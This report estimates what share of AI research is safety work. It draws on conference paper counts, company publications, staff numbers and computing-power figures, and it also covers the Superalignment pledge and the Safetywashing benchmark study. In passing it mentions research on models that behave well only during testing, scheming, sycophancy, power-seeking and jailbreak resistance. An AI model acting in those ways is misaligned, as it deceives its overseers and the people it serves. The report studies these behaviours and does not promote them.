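The 2026 figure covers only ICLR and ICML, because NeurIPS 2026 had not yet taken place. Leaving out NeurIPS probably makes little difference, since the three conferences have had similar shares of safety papers. If NeurIPS accepts 6,000 papers and safety's share of them is no higher than the 2025 average, the full-year figure would be about 7.6%.

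According to the tally, the rise since 2019 is roughly 25-fold, but that figure is based on just nine safety papers in 2019. If the model had found twelve, the rise would be 19-fold, and if it had found six, 37-fold. The increase since 2023, a little over fivefold, is more reliable because it starts from 101 safety papers.

The makers say their figures measure how far safety has entered mainstream AI research, not the whole safety field, much of which publishes in workshops, preprints, reports and blog posts. They also warn that the boundary between safety and the neighbouring classes is unclear. They wanted to score each paper's relevance to existential risk but found that language models judge this badly, so papers on marginal and central topics count equally.

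They also looked for the organisations behind the safety papers. A program searched each paper's first page and acknowledgements for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and a language model checked the matches. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text they could get, 150 (16%) had a connection to at least one entry on the list, compared with five out of nine in 2019.

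The list's makers estimate that they missed around 10% of affiliations, but correcting for that would only raise 150 to about 167. Most of the growth has therefore come from researchers with no visible tie to the dedicated safety organisations. Even Open Philanthropy, by far the most frequently credited philanthropic funder, is acknowledged in only 120 safety papers over the whole period, about 5%. A total of safety foundations' grants would therefore leave out the money behind most of these papers.

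### Silva and Oduro's ten conferences

Silva and Oduro covered the three conferences in the tally and added AAAI (a general AI conference), three conferences on language processing, and three on ethics and society. They collected only main-track papers, leaving out workshops and the separate tracks for datasets and benchmarks. A team with a new safety benchmark might well submit it to a datasets and benchmarks track, so their count misses some of the work that the benchmark catalogues record.

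They sorted the papers in two stages. They first used a language model to assign each paper to one of their four classes, with instructions to choose safety or ethics in doubtful cases. This produced 3,172 possible safety papers, 4.6% of the total. They then used a model with more detailed instructions to judge how central safety was to each of these papers, and removed those that treated it as a side note. This left 2,182 papers.

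The instructions include rules for borderline cases. Research on the inner workings of models in general counts as safety, even if it studies a toy model, but explanations for the people affected by a decision count as ethics. Attacks on language models count as safety, while attacks on narrow image classifiers count as reliability. Privacy research normally counts as ethics, but an attack that extracts private training data from a language model counts as safety.

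Safety's share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, while ethics' share stayed between 5% and 7%. The machine-learning and language-processing conferences accounted for 97% of the safety papers.

Silva and Oduro describe this as roughly a thirteenfold increase in share, but the multiple depends heavily on the second stage. They report that the share after the first stage was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher in every year. It would then be 2% or slightly more in 2020 and about 8% in 2025, closer to a fourfold increase. These figures imply that the second stage removed most of the 2020 candidates and kept most of the 2025 ones. The share rises by about six percentage points with or without the second stage, so that is the safer figure to quote.

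Silva and Oduro's results agree closely with the tally of three conferences. Both show a safety share of 1.5% in 2023. The tally shows 4.2% for 2024 and 6.1% for 2025, while Silva and Oduro report 4.0% and 6.4%.

The agreement between the two counts shows that the method gives stable results, but not that its definition of safety is right. For the three conferences they share, the two teams collected almost the same papers, and in 2023 both had exactly 6,619 papers. They also used models from the same family, DeepSeek, and nearly the same four classes, so if the definition is wrong, both counts are wrong in the same way.

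### A wider definition at the same kind of venue

Roytburg and Miller (2025) used a broader definition in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, a study of how rarely safety and ethics researchers work together. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Nine were general conferences on machine learning or language processing, and three specialised in ethics, fairness or security.

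The researchers compiled 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords by hand from surveys of each field, and excluded papers that contained none of them. They then used a language model to classify whether each remaining paper was actually about safety or ethics, which left 6,442.

They used the keywords again to separate the two fields, dividing each paper's number of safety keywords by its total number of safety and ethics keywords. A paper with three safety keywords and no ethics keywords scored 1 and counted as pure safety. One with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scored 0.75 and counted as mixed. This gave 2,874 pure safety papers and 609 mixed ones.

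Pure safety papers make up 2.8% of the collection, or 3.4% with mixed papers included. The definition covers robustness and explainability, which Silva and Oduro mostly place in their reliability class, so one would expect a figure well above their 3.1%.

The main reason Roytburg and Miller's figure isn't higher may be that the databases they used did not yet include the 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML. These are two of the largest conferences, and safety's share was highest that year. If safety made up about 6% of those papers, as in the tally, removing them from Silva and Oduro's count would lower safety's share there from 3.1% to about 2.7%. The keyword filter may also have missed safety papers that use unusual vocabulary.

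Despite their similar totals, the two studies also differ widely in which papers they count as safety research. When Silva and Oduro matched the two sets of papers, only 27% of those in Roytburg and Miller's safety category were also in their own.

### The four counts together

| Count | Collection | Years | Definition | Safety papers | Share | Latest year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO, earlier edition | English-language AI articles | 2018–2023 | Broad | About 45,000 | About 2% | – |
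| ETO, newer edition (calculated from its tables) | English-language AI articles | 2019–2024 | Broad | About 56,000 | About 3% | – |
| Conference tally | 3 conferences | 2019–2026 | Narrow | 2,328 of 55,794 | 4.2% | 8.3% (2026, partial) |
| Silva and Oduro | 10 conferences | 2020–2025 | Narrow | 2,182 of 69,290 | 3.1% | 6.4% (2025) |
| Roytburg and Miller | 12 conferences | 2020–2025, without NeurIPS and ICML 2025 | Broad | 2,874 of 102,329 | 2.8% | – |

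The 8.3% and 2% figures cover different years, so they don't show that researchers at the top conferences are four times as interested in safety as everyone else. From 2019 to 2024, 585 of the tally's 31,566 papers were about safety, or 1.9%, compared with about 3% in ETO's figure for the same years. The tally's share was under 1% in the five years up to 2023, when hardly anyone at these conferences worked on safety in the narrow sense.

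So the conference tally's headline figure is higher because of the years it covers, even though its narrower definition lowers the figure. The effect of the venues is harder to isolate. If fewer than about 60% of the articles that ETO counts would meet the narrow definition, then the selective conferences publish proportionally more narrow safety research than the literature at large. That seems likely to me because much of ETO's definition concerns robustness, explainability and bias, but nobody has applied the narrow definition to ETO's collection.

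Under the broad definition, there is little sign that safety's share differs between venues. Roytburg and Miller's figure of 2.8% to 3.4% for conferences is close to the 3% for all AI articles, though the two estimates cover different periods and use very different methods.

The conference figures for 2025 and 2026 are the most recent, but they cover only papers accepted at a few venues. No count of the wider literature goes beyond 2024.

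### What the counts leave out

The conference counts leave out preprints that never reach a conference. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints because they have not been peer reviewed, many are early versions of conference papers and would be counted twice, and searching all of them for relevant work was impractical. ETO includes preprints and avoids most of the double counting by removing duplicates.

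None of the four counts covers blog posts. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020), an early count that relied on keyword searches, noted that a considerable amount of interesting safety work appeared only in preprints, blogs and the comments under them. It added that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit safety group, had decided for security reasons not to publish most of its work.

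Safety researchers may well use blogs more than other AI researchers do, in which case the counts understate safety's share. The effect on ETO's figure would be small, because raising the share from 3% to 4% would take nearly 19,000 extra safety items, even with no blog posts added on other AI topics. The conference figures are more sensitive, since a thousand extra safety items would double the total for 2026, but a fair count would also have to add preprints and posts on other AI topics.

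The tally also excludes rejected papers. Its three conferences accept between 20% and 30% of submissions. If reviewers are harsher or kinder to safety papers than to others, safety's share of accepted papers will differ from its share of submissions. Some of the rise since 2023 could reflect a change in reviewers' tastes, but only a very large change could explain much of a fivefold increase.

The omission of work in other languages mostly affects ETO's count, which includes only articles with an English title or abstract. ETO's collection also lacks many journals available only in China. About 1.5% of the Chinese articles it does contain concern safety. If the missing ones are similar, adding half a million such articles, for example, would lower the worldwide share from about 3.0% to 2.7%.

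All four counts omit unpublished company and military research, and ETO has no way of knowing how much of either exists.

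## Safety work inside AI companies: papers, staff and computing power

AI companies publish too little for outsiders to work out how much of their effort goes into safety. The most direct figure comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. About 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one week of July 2026 went to safety work, according to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. For other companies, outsiders have to rely on publications, rough estimates of staff numbers, and what employees tell journalists.

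### Counting publications

Conference counts give little information about any one company, partly because companies also publish research on their own websites. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) counted 59 blog posts on OpenAI's website (2016 to 2025), 86 on Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers on Google DeepMind's, where the index only starts in 2023.

Finke gave the titles to a language model, which estimated how likely each item was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. An item counted as safety if its safety probability rounded up to one. Finke then fitted a curve to show how the safety share of each company's items changed over time. OpenAI's share rose, DeepMind's rose slightly, and Anthropic's clearly fell. Finke concludes that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company comes mostly from its work around 2023, and that people judging only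 by current output might rate it about the same as OpenAI.

The data are too sparse to rank the companies. Finke's confidence intervals overlap or nearly overlap, even at the 90% level, which gives narrower intervals than the usual 95%. OpenAI averaged about six posts a year. If three of six posts are about safety, a 90% interval for the underlying share runs from roughly 15% to 85%. Fitting a curve helps because it uses data from neighbouring years to estimate each year's share, but six posts a year is still very few.

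The items counted also differ between companies. A post on a company's front page is more significant than an entry in an index of papers, and Finke thinks OpenAI is more selective about what it posts than Anthropic is. Finke suggests counting preprints instead, perhaps weighted by number of authors. Of the three companies' figures, Finke thinks DeepMind's comes closest to reflecting how researchers spend their time.

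Readers who replied to a forum copy of *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* found more serious problems. One pointed out that Anthropic publishes many of its safety posts only on a separate alignment site, which Finke's program didn't search. If Anthropic moved more of its safety work there, the safety share on its main site would fall even if the research didn't change. Finke accepted the criticism and planned a second version.

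Another reader objected that DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to language models. If, for example, 40 of its 233 papers were about safety and 100 were about subjects like biology or weather, safety's share would be 17% with the science papers included and 30% without them. Finke has released the model's labels, so anyone could leave out the "other" class, but the model used only titles and may well have labeled some of the science as capability work.

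The same reader's main objection was that the leading developers rarely share their work on improving frontier models at all, whereas Finke had expected successful results to appear after a delay of about six months. The reader added that many of these developers still regularly publish safety work, even when it is commercially useful.

### How secrecy raises the published share

Selective publication can make safety's share of a company's research appear to grow when it hasn't changed. Suppose a company finishes 100 research projects every year, 20 on safety and 80 on capabilities. It publishes all its safety work but publishes less of its capabilities work each year.

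| Year | Safety projects published | Capability projects published | Published safety share | True safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 80 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 20 | 30 | 40% | 20% |
| 3 | 20 | 5 | 80% | 20% |

Safety's share of the company's published papers quadruples while the company's research stays the same, so someone who counted the papers would wrongly conclude that the company was turning to safety.

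The correction is simple in principle:

published safety-to-capability ratio = true ratio × (fraction of safety work published / fraction of capability work published)

In year 2 the company publishes all its safety work and 37.5% of its capability work, so the published ratio of safety to capability work is about 2.7 times the true one. An outsider who knew that multiple could calculate the true ratio from the published one, but companies don't disclose it, and it probably changes as competition intensifies.

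The rise in OpenAI's share could therefore reflect more safety research, more secrecy about capabilities, or both. Secrecy about capabilities can't explain the fall in Anthropic's share, because it would push the share up. Finke suggests that the people at Anthropic who build products such as Claude Code have become more vocal, which would lower the published share even if the company did as much safety research as before.

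Companies are also selective about which safety work they publish. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* notes that research on models' inner workings is fairly harmless to publish, but some research on resisting attacks could teach attackers how to get past the defences.

### What kinds of safety work companies publish

That paper is the most careful survey of company safety research, though it is now two years old. Delaney, Guest and Williams looked for papers from January 2022 to July 2024 by Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. They searched the companies' websites by hand and used a program to search a preprint server for papers with safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They found 80 papers relevant to making AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse.

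The survey didn't count the companies' other papers, so its figures show how safety research divides among topics but not safety's share of all research. Of the 80 papers, 31 were about improving the use of human feedback in training, 19 about models' inner workings, 10 about robustness and 9 about safety evaluations. The other 11 fell into five smaller categories. The survey found no papers specifically about risks from interactions between AI systems, and none about controlling AI systems that might be working against their developers.

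The largest category, training on human feedback, has the most obvious commercial value. The method began as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots more helpful. Counting all 31 papers in this category as capability work would cut the safety total from 80 to 49. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear boundary between safety and capability work.

Nobody seems to have repeated the survey for 2025 or 2026, and company practice has changed a lot since the survey. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time, and Soni reports that the company screens every action before an agent carries it out. This is a large effort to control AI systems, but a count of papers would not include it unless somebody published a paper on it.

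### Counting safety staff

Estimates of safety staff are even rougher. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), a newspaper column, suggests that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. A published summary of the tally puts it at 373 people, or 3.4% of staff at four companies, which implies about 11,000 employees in total. The summary also criticises the tally for not defining a safety role, which could include alignment researchers, people who try to break models, trust-and-safety staff and policy staff, all of whom do very different jobs.

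Companies also vary widely around the average. According to press reports, OpenAI has roughly 200 safety staff, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has two or three.

A September 2025 tally of the whole AI safety field came to about 1,100 full-time equivalents, roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. Its author used an AI search tool to find organisations, then visited their websites and estimated how many people at each worked on safety. The technical list includes 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, who together make up about a seventh of the technical total.

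This tally counts 25 safety staff at OpenAI, including 10 in governance, which is an eighth of the figure in press reports six months later. OpenAI was growing, but hardly that fast, so most of the gap must come from what each source counted as safety work. The tally's estimates for companies are also based partly on their research agendas and published work, so they are not independent of the publication counts, and a secretive company would look small on both.

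Other entries have problems too. One organisation appears twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in another. A researcher at a university centre listed with 10 people said the right number was about 18. Somebody at another centre, listed with 25, thought perhaps a quarter of its staff worked on the relevant risks. The tally also leaves out many Chinese groups, and academics who work on safety without calling themselves safety researchers. The total is probably too low, but it's hard to say by how much.

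Safety's share of all staff also falls whenever a company hires more salespeople. Its share of research staff would be a better figure, but outsiders would have to guess at both numbers.

### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date" for this problem over the next four years. The promise covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by that date, though people often remember it as a fifth of all the company's computing power.

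The difference grows every year. Suppose the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, and its total capacity doubled annually, reaching 800 units in the fourth year. Reserving a fifth of the original chips would give alignment research 20 units a year, which is 20% of the total in the first year but only 2.5% in the fourth.

The pledge could also mean much less than that. A source told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that nobody explained to the team whether the pledge meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% at first with most of it in the final year. At 5 units a year, alignment's share in the example would fall from 5% to 0.6%.

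On any reading except the last, the Superalignment team didn't get what OpenAI had promised. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20% of the July 2023 computing power, and that OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down its requests for more. A *New Yorker* investigation, as summarised by Tech Brew, put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. OpenAI disbanded the team, then about 25 people, in May 2024.

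Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to his questions. But the sources agreed on the main point, and Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power.

OpenAI disputes that the promise was to that team. It told US senators in 2024 that the pledge had always covered safety work across the company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, reaffirmed a commitment of at least 20%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*.

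The original announcement partly supports OpenAI, because it said that many teams would contribute. But it reserved the computing power for aligning superintelligent systems, and described the new team's work as additional to existing work on the safety of current products. Counting routine product safety towards the 20% would be a very loose reading of it. The four years don't end until July 2027, so OpenAI could still technically keep its promise, and by then a fifth of its 2023 computing power will probably be a small part of its total. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published figures that would let anyone check.

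Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports a different 20%, which is easy to confuse with the pledge. This figure describes the ongoing use of computing power for monitoring, none of which has to be research. If a job needs 100 units of computing power and monitoring adds 20, monitoring takes a sixth of the total. OpenAI could perhaps count monitoring under the "safety across the company" version of the pledge, but not easily under the version it published in 2023.

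### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that safety took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research, and about 12% of the part used for research that AI systems carried out themselves. It hasn't promised to keep to the 6% figure. If the total includes the AI-led research, that research used at most about half of the computing power, because otherwise its safety work alone would exceed 6% of the total.

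The company calls these figures conservative because, Soni explains, it classed as capability work any work that advanced both safety and capabilities equally. If such dual-purpose work used another 10% of research computing power, crediting half of it to safety would raise safety's share from 6% to 11%. For safety to reach the third of research budgets that Bengio, Hinton and colleagues call for, dual-purpose work would have to use at least 27% of the computing power, even if all of it were credited to safety. Anthropic also notes that some safety research depends more on people than on computing power, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026).

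Ghaffary's account of these figures, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, loses some of their meaning. It says that 6% to 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went toward "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. This presents a total and one of its parts as a range, and describes safety research as monitoring. It also suggests that the percentages are shares of all the company's computing power, including what it uses to serve customers, rather than of research computing power alone. If serving customers used half of the total, 6% of research computing power would be 3% of the whole.

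A single week is also a short sample. A week with a large training run would show a lower safety share if Anthropic counts such runs as research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that independent evaluators working inside the company will monitor figures like these, which should make it harder to pick a flattering week.

### The measure closest to effort

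Of these measures, computing power comes closest to showing how much effort a company puts into safety. Companies ration it, so whatever a safety team gets is unavailable to capability teams. Staff numbers alone aren't enough. The Superalignment team had about 25 people working on alignment, but according to Kahn, a lack of computing power held back their more ambitious ideas.

The main argument for counting staff instead is that some good safety research needs very little computing power. A company could employ many people on safety theory and still report that safety work uses a tiny share of its computing power. So the best disclosure would also give safety's share of research staff time.

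For the computing figures to be useful, companies would need to cover a whole year and list research, large training runs and customer use separately. They would also need to separate safety research from monitoring, publish their rule for sorting projects, and let an outsider check a sample. Business Today reports that Anthropic wants other developers to publish comparable figures but acknowledges that no standard method exists. Dual-purpose work should have its own line so that readers can decide how to count it. Anthropic must already have identified that work to count it as capability research, so publishing the number should take little extra work.

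## How definitions and sorting errors change the count

Anthropic had to choose a label for research that advanced both safety and capabilities, and people who count papers or benchmarks face similar choices repeatedly. In the tally of three conferences, safety's share is 4.2% with every subfield included and 1.6% without three subfields that critics could plausibly call something else. Labelling mistakes can matter as much as definitions. Safety papers are rare, so mislabelling even a small share of the other papers as safety adds many false ones to the count.

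### Work that could carry either label

Developers often teach chatbots to follow instructions by asking people which of two answers they prefer, then training the model to produce answers like the preferred ones. This looks like safety work because a model that misreads its instructions can do harm, and because the same method teaches it to refuse dangerous requests. It also has commercial value. *Safetywashing* lists the objection that this is only "business alignment", since many of the preferences concern tasks like writing code and editing text.

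Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model. Many safety researchers value this work because it might one day expose a model that behaves well only during testing. But much of it is basic science, and understanding a model better can also help someone make it more capable.

Adversarial robustness is the ability to handle inputs designed to cause mistakes, such as a road sign with misleading stickers. Work on it could count as safety research because it defends against attackers, or as capability work because a carmaker would want its cars to read road signs correctly even if it had no interest in safety research.

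A hiring program that marks down women harms people now, so research on bias is safety research in the ordinary sense. The argument for counting bias research separately is that it has its own conferences and methods, and that a total including it doesn't show how much work addresses catastrophic risk.

Dangerous-capability evaluations can serve either safety or capability work. A company could use a hacking test to decide whether a model is safe to release or to guide the development of a better hacking tool. Measuring a danger also does not, by itself, reduce it.

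### The same examples under two definitions

ETO's definition of safety research depends on what an AI system is meant to do. When nobody has stated the intention, ETO assumes that the designers didn't intend anything a reasonable outsider would condemn. A self-driving car that kills a pedestrian or a program that illegally discriminates has therefore failed at its intended function, so research on preventing either failure counts as safety research.

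Silva and Oduro look instead at the type of system and the type of risk. The table applies both teams' published rules to the same invented papers. The labels are interpretations of those rules, and neither team has classified these examples.

| Subject of the paper | ETO | Silva and Oduro |
|---|---|---|
| Training a chatbot to follow its users' intentions | Safety | Safety |
| Getting a chatbot to ignore its safeguards | Safety | Safety |
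| Finding how a toy model does addition | Unclear | Safety |
| Explaining to applicants why a bank refused them a loan | Safety | Ethics |
| Protecting an image classifier from misleading stickers | Safety | Reliability |
| Removing gender bias from a hiring program | Safety | Ethics |
| Testing whether a chatbot can help someone break into a computer | Probably safety | Safety |
| Arguing about what fairness ought to mean | Not safety | Ethics |
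| Using AI to detect intruders on a company's network | Not safety | General |

The narrow definition includes some work that the broad one excludes. The toy model, for example, clearly counts as safety work for Silva and Oduro. ETO normally includes explainability, but it also requires a direct connection to how AI systems behave in real use.

ETO's definition excludes articles whose subject or argument is unclear, whereas Silva and Oduro kept such papers in their first stage.

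Some disagreements, such as Silva and Oduro's low overlap with Roytburg and Miller, are about more than scope. Of the 1,882 matched papers in Roytburg and Miller's safety category, Silva and Oduro's first stage put 27% in safety, 31% in reliability, 10% in ethics and 32% in the general class.

Whether the papers in the reliability class count as safety research depends mostly on the definition. The 32% in the general class are harder to explain that way. Silva and Oduro say these papers use safety vocabulary in another sense, as in "conservative" methods for training an AI system by trial and error. If they are right, about 600 of the 1,882 papers were misclassified under either definition. The teams agreed much more about ethics, where Silva and Oduro gave the same label to 81% of the other team's papers.

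### Recounting the conference papers

The tally of three conferences gives each safety paper one subfield, so anyone can recalculate the share without the subfields they doubt.

| What counts as safety | Papers | Share of all 55,794 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the tally's safety class | 2,328 | 4.2% |
| Without interpretability (657) | 1,671 | 3.0% |
| Also without alignment training (457) and adversarial robustness (298) | 916 | 1.6% |
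| Only dangerous-capability evaluations, scheming and deception, control, and biorisk | 101 | 0.2% |
| Only dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 0.1% |

Control here means keeping an AI system from doing damage even if it is working against its developers. A critic who counts only the last few subjects as safety could put the share of safety papers at one in 550, while others get one in 24 from the same data.

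Silva and Oduro's data show the effect of broadening the definition instead. Their safety papers make up 3.1% of the ten conferences' output. Adding the 690 ethics papers on stereotypes and social bias would raise the share to 4.1%, and adding all 1,778 papers on fairness and discrimination would raise it to 5.7%. Including every ethics paper would raise it to 9.2%, about three times the original figure. That total still excludes the reliability class, part of which a broad definition would include.

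Removing a subfield can also change the trend. Interpretability and monitoring made up 56% of Silva and Oduro's safety papers in 2020 but only 33% in 2025. A stricter definition that excluded them would make safety's share smaller in both years but its growth faster. The share would rise from about 0.2% to 4.3%, roughly twentyfold instead of thirteenfold.

### Why one count has 55 evaluations and another has 11

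Silva and Oduro found only 11 papers mainly about dangerous-capability evaluations, even though they searched about 13,500 more papers than the tally's makers did. The difference is probably due in part to the years covered. The tally includes 2026, which accounts for about 1,000 of its 2,328 safety papers, and its makers say that such evaluations hardly appeared at these conferences in the early years.

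The lists of subfields differ as well. Silva and Oduro had separate categories for tests of harm and trustworthiness (91 papers) and for audits (13 papers). The tally's published list has neither, so a general test of harmful behaviour might well be counted under dangerous-capability evaluations. Silva and Oduro's three categories together contain 115 papers, though their second stage could have lowered that figure further.

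Both numbers are probably too low for the conferences as a whole. Silva and Oduro left out the datasets and benchmarks tracks, and the matching paper totals for 2023 suggest that the tally excludes them too.

### An empirical test of safety benchmarks

The arguments so far depend on the purpose of the research. *Safetywashing* proposes a test that does not: whether more capable models reliably score higher on a safety benchmark. If they do, a developer can improve its models' scores without doing any extra work on safety.

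Ren and colleagues collected results for 26 chat models and 27 base models, which developers have not yet trained to hold conversations. The chat models ranged from a tiny version of Qwen 1.5 to Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B. All of them have scores on twelve capability benchmarks, which cover subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.

The researchers then reduced the twelve results to one capability score for each model. They put all the benchmarks on the same scale, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination that varied most from model to model:

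capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z₁ is the model's rescaled result on the first benchmark and w₁ is that benchmark's weight. This single score captured 71% of the variation among chat models and 78% among base models.

In the last step, Ren and colleagues compared the models' ranking on capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. They scored every safety benchmark so that a higher result meant a safer model. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. The researchers treated correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

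| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common falsehoods | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving good answers in conversation | 79% |
| GPQA | Answering hard science questions | 78% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to bypass safeguards | −31% |
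| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes when facts are missing | −37% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating a user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −88% |

*Safetywashing* concludes that around half of the safety benchmarks it tested often track general capability. Its main results for language models include 22 correlations, 10 of them above 40%.

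That half can't be applied to all safety benchmarks, because Ren and colleagues chose well-known tests rather than a random sample. Some of their choices are also odd for safety benchmarks. They included GPQA and QuALITY because researchers had used them in experiments on supervising very capable models, but Stanford HAI lists GPQA as a capability benchmark. Without those two, MT-Bench, and a chatbot leaderboard based on users' votes, 6 of the remaining 18 correlations are above 40%.

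### How a scoring rule can hide a safety property

The most convincing example concerns calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. One common measure, the Brier score, had a 96% correlation with accuracy among chat models. A purer measure of calibration error had a correlation of only 20%. *Safetywashing* explains the difference by splitting the Brier score in two:

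Brier score = average of (a − c)² + average of a(1 − a)

Here c is the model's stated confidence, and a is the fraction of its answers at that confidence that are correct. The first average measures calibration, but the second gets smaller as a model becomes very accurate, however poorly calibrated it is.

Suppose one model is always 80% confident and gets 90% of its answers right. Its Brier score is 0.10, of which 0.01 comes from miscalibration. Another model is always 60% confident and gets 60% right, so its score is 0.24, with nothing added for miscalibration. Lower scores are better, so the miscalibrated model scores better than the perfectly calibrated one. If a developer reported only the Brier score, a gain in accuracy would look like progress on calibration.

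### Does correlation make a test a capability test?

A safety benchmark's scores can correlate with capability across past models even if the benchmark doesn't measure capability. The companies with the most capable models may also spend the most on safety training. If every company doubled its safety work each time it released a better model, refusals of harmful requests would rise along with capability, even if capability didn't cause the increase.

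Safety training can't explain all the correlations, though. TruthfulQA's correlation was still 70% among base models, which haven't had the usual chat and safety training. That is good evidence that TruthfulQA mostly measures general knowledge and accuracy.

A benchmark can also measure a real safety property that improves with capability. *Safetywashing* accepts this, but argues that safety researchers should work on problems that scaling alone won't solve. That is an argument about priorities, and it doesn't show that the benchmark should be counted as capability work.

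Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing two versions of the same model, with and without a new safety method. A higher TruthfulQA score would then be harder to attribute to a bigger model. Ren and colleagues know about this solution but don't trust it, because earlier researchers stopped using such controls once a benchmark became popular.

Their results also describe models from 2024 and earlier, and the correlation can change. They think some older robustness tests once measured something distinctive but no longer do. They recommend that makers of new safety benchmarks report the correlation and that others recheck it as training methods change.

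Dangerous-capability evaluations show why the sign of the correlation matters. Safety scores on WMDP have an almost perfect negative correlation with capability, because better models know more about biological weapons. *Safetywashing* treats the benchmark as useful for safety research because a developer can't improve its safety score just by making a better model and would have to suppress that knowledge.

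This test would also divide research papers differently from the narrow definition. The benchmarks for alignment and scalable oversight (supervising systems that people can't easily check) had high correlations. Removing those two subfields from the conference tally would leave 1,707 papers, or 3.1%. The main bias benchmarks had low correlations, so bias research would fit the safety label better than training on human preferences would. The recalculation is crude, because a subfield whose popular benchmarks are poor isn't necessarily all capability research. *Safetywashing* also didn't test interpretability.

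### The people a narrow definition leaves out

Silva and Oduro chose the narrow definition but criticize it in their paper. They argue that safety researchers treat some harms as catastrophes and others as mere bias based on who suffers, rather than how severe the harm is. This distinction affects company policy. Most companies' frameworks for severe AI risks set thresholds for weapons, hacking and loss of control but none for racial discrimination, though Silva and Oduro name Nvidia and Cohere as exceptions.

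Their best example is research on methods meant to make models safer. Several papers found that filters for toxic language, and training meant to make models behave well, harmed speakers of African American English. Silva and Oduro's rules put these papers in ethics, so a count of safety research under those rules leaves out studies of harm that safety measures caused.

They acknowledge that this result follows partly from their rules, so they looked for evidence that didn't depend on the labels. One of their measures, the number of safety papers that mention race (8 out of 2,182), still depends on the labels, because a paper about racial bias in a chatbot would normally have been classed as ethics already. A better measure is the wording of the 254 papers in either class that focus on race. Only three describe racial harm in the language of safety, which suggests that the researchers themselves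 rarely think of it as a safety issue.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) make a different argument for breadth in *AI Safety for Everyone*. They worry that equating safety with existential risk drives away researchers who have other reasons for working on safety. It may also mislead the public about what the field does, and turn people who doubt existential risk against safety measures in general. Their review of 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers found a large amount of practical work on present-day systems. The largest group dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs.

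Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's search may have contributed to that result. They looked for AI papers containing words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" is a standard word in research on noisy data. However, they read the papers and kept only 383 of the 2,783 they found. Their review shows that plenty of safety research has nothing to do with existential risk, but the size of each group is less informative.

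The main reason to keep the narrow definition is to help readers judge whether enough people are working on loss of control. A total made up mostly of work on noisy images and hiring programs is little help with that. In Silva and Oduro's data, control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations, and biorisk account for just 28 papers. That shortage is hard to see even in the narrow total, and a broad total would hide it. Keeping reliability separate also prevents ordinary improvements in accuracy from counting as safety progress.

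The drawback is that "safety" sounds like it covers everything that protects people from AI. Publishing the classes side by side would help, since readers could add them up as they liked. Silva and Oduro warn against absorbing race research into safety on the safety field's existing terms, so they don't simply want it moved into the safety column.

### Errors when safety papers are rare

Even a perfect definition gives the wrong share if a classifier applies it badly. Let p be the true safety share. Recall, r, is the fraction of true safety papers that the classifier finds. The false-positive rate, f, is the fraction of all other papers that it wrongly labels as safety. Then:

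observed share = r × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose that 2% of papers are about safety, and a classifier finds 80% of them but also mislabels 1% of the rest as safety. In 10,000 papers, it finds 160 of the 200 safety papers and adds 98 of the 9,800 others, for a total of 258, or 2.6%. If it mislabels 3% of the others, it adds 294, and the measured share rises to 4.5%, more than twice the true figure. Most of the papers it labels as safety are then about something else, even though it classifies 97% of non-safety papers correctly.

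Rearranging the formula gives the true share:

p = (observed share − f) / (r − f)

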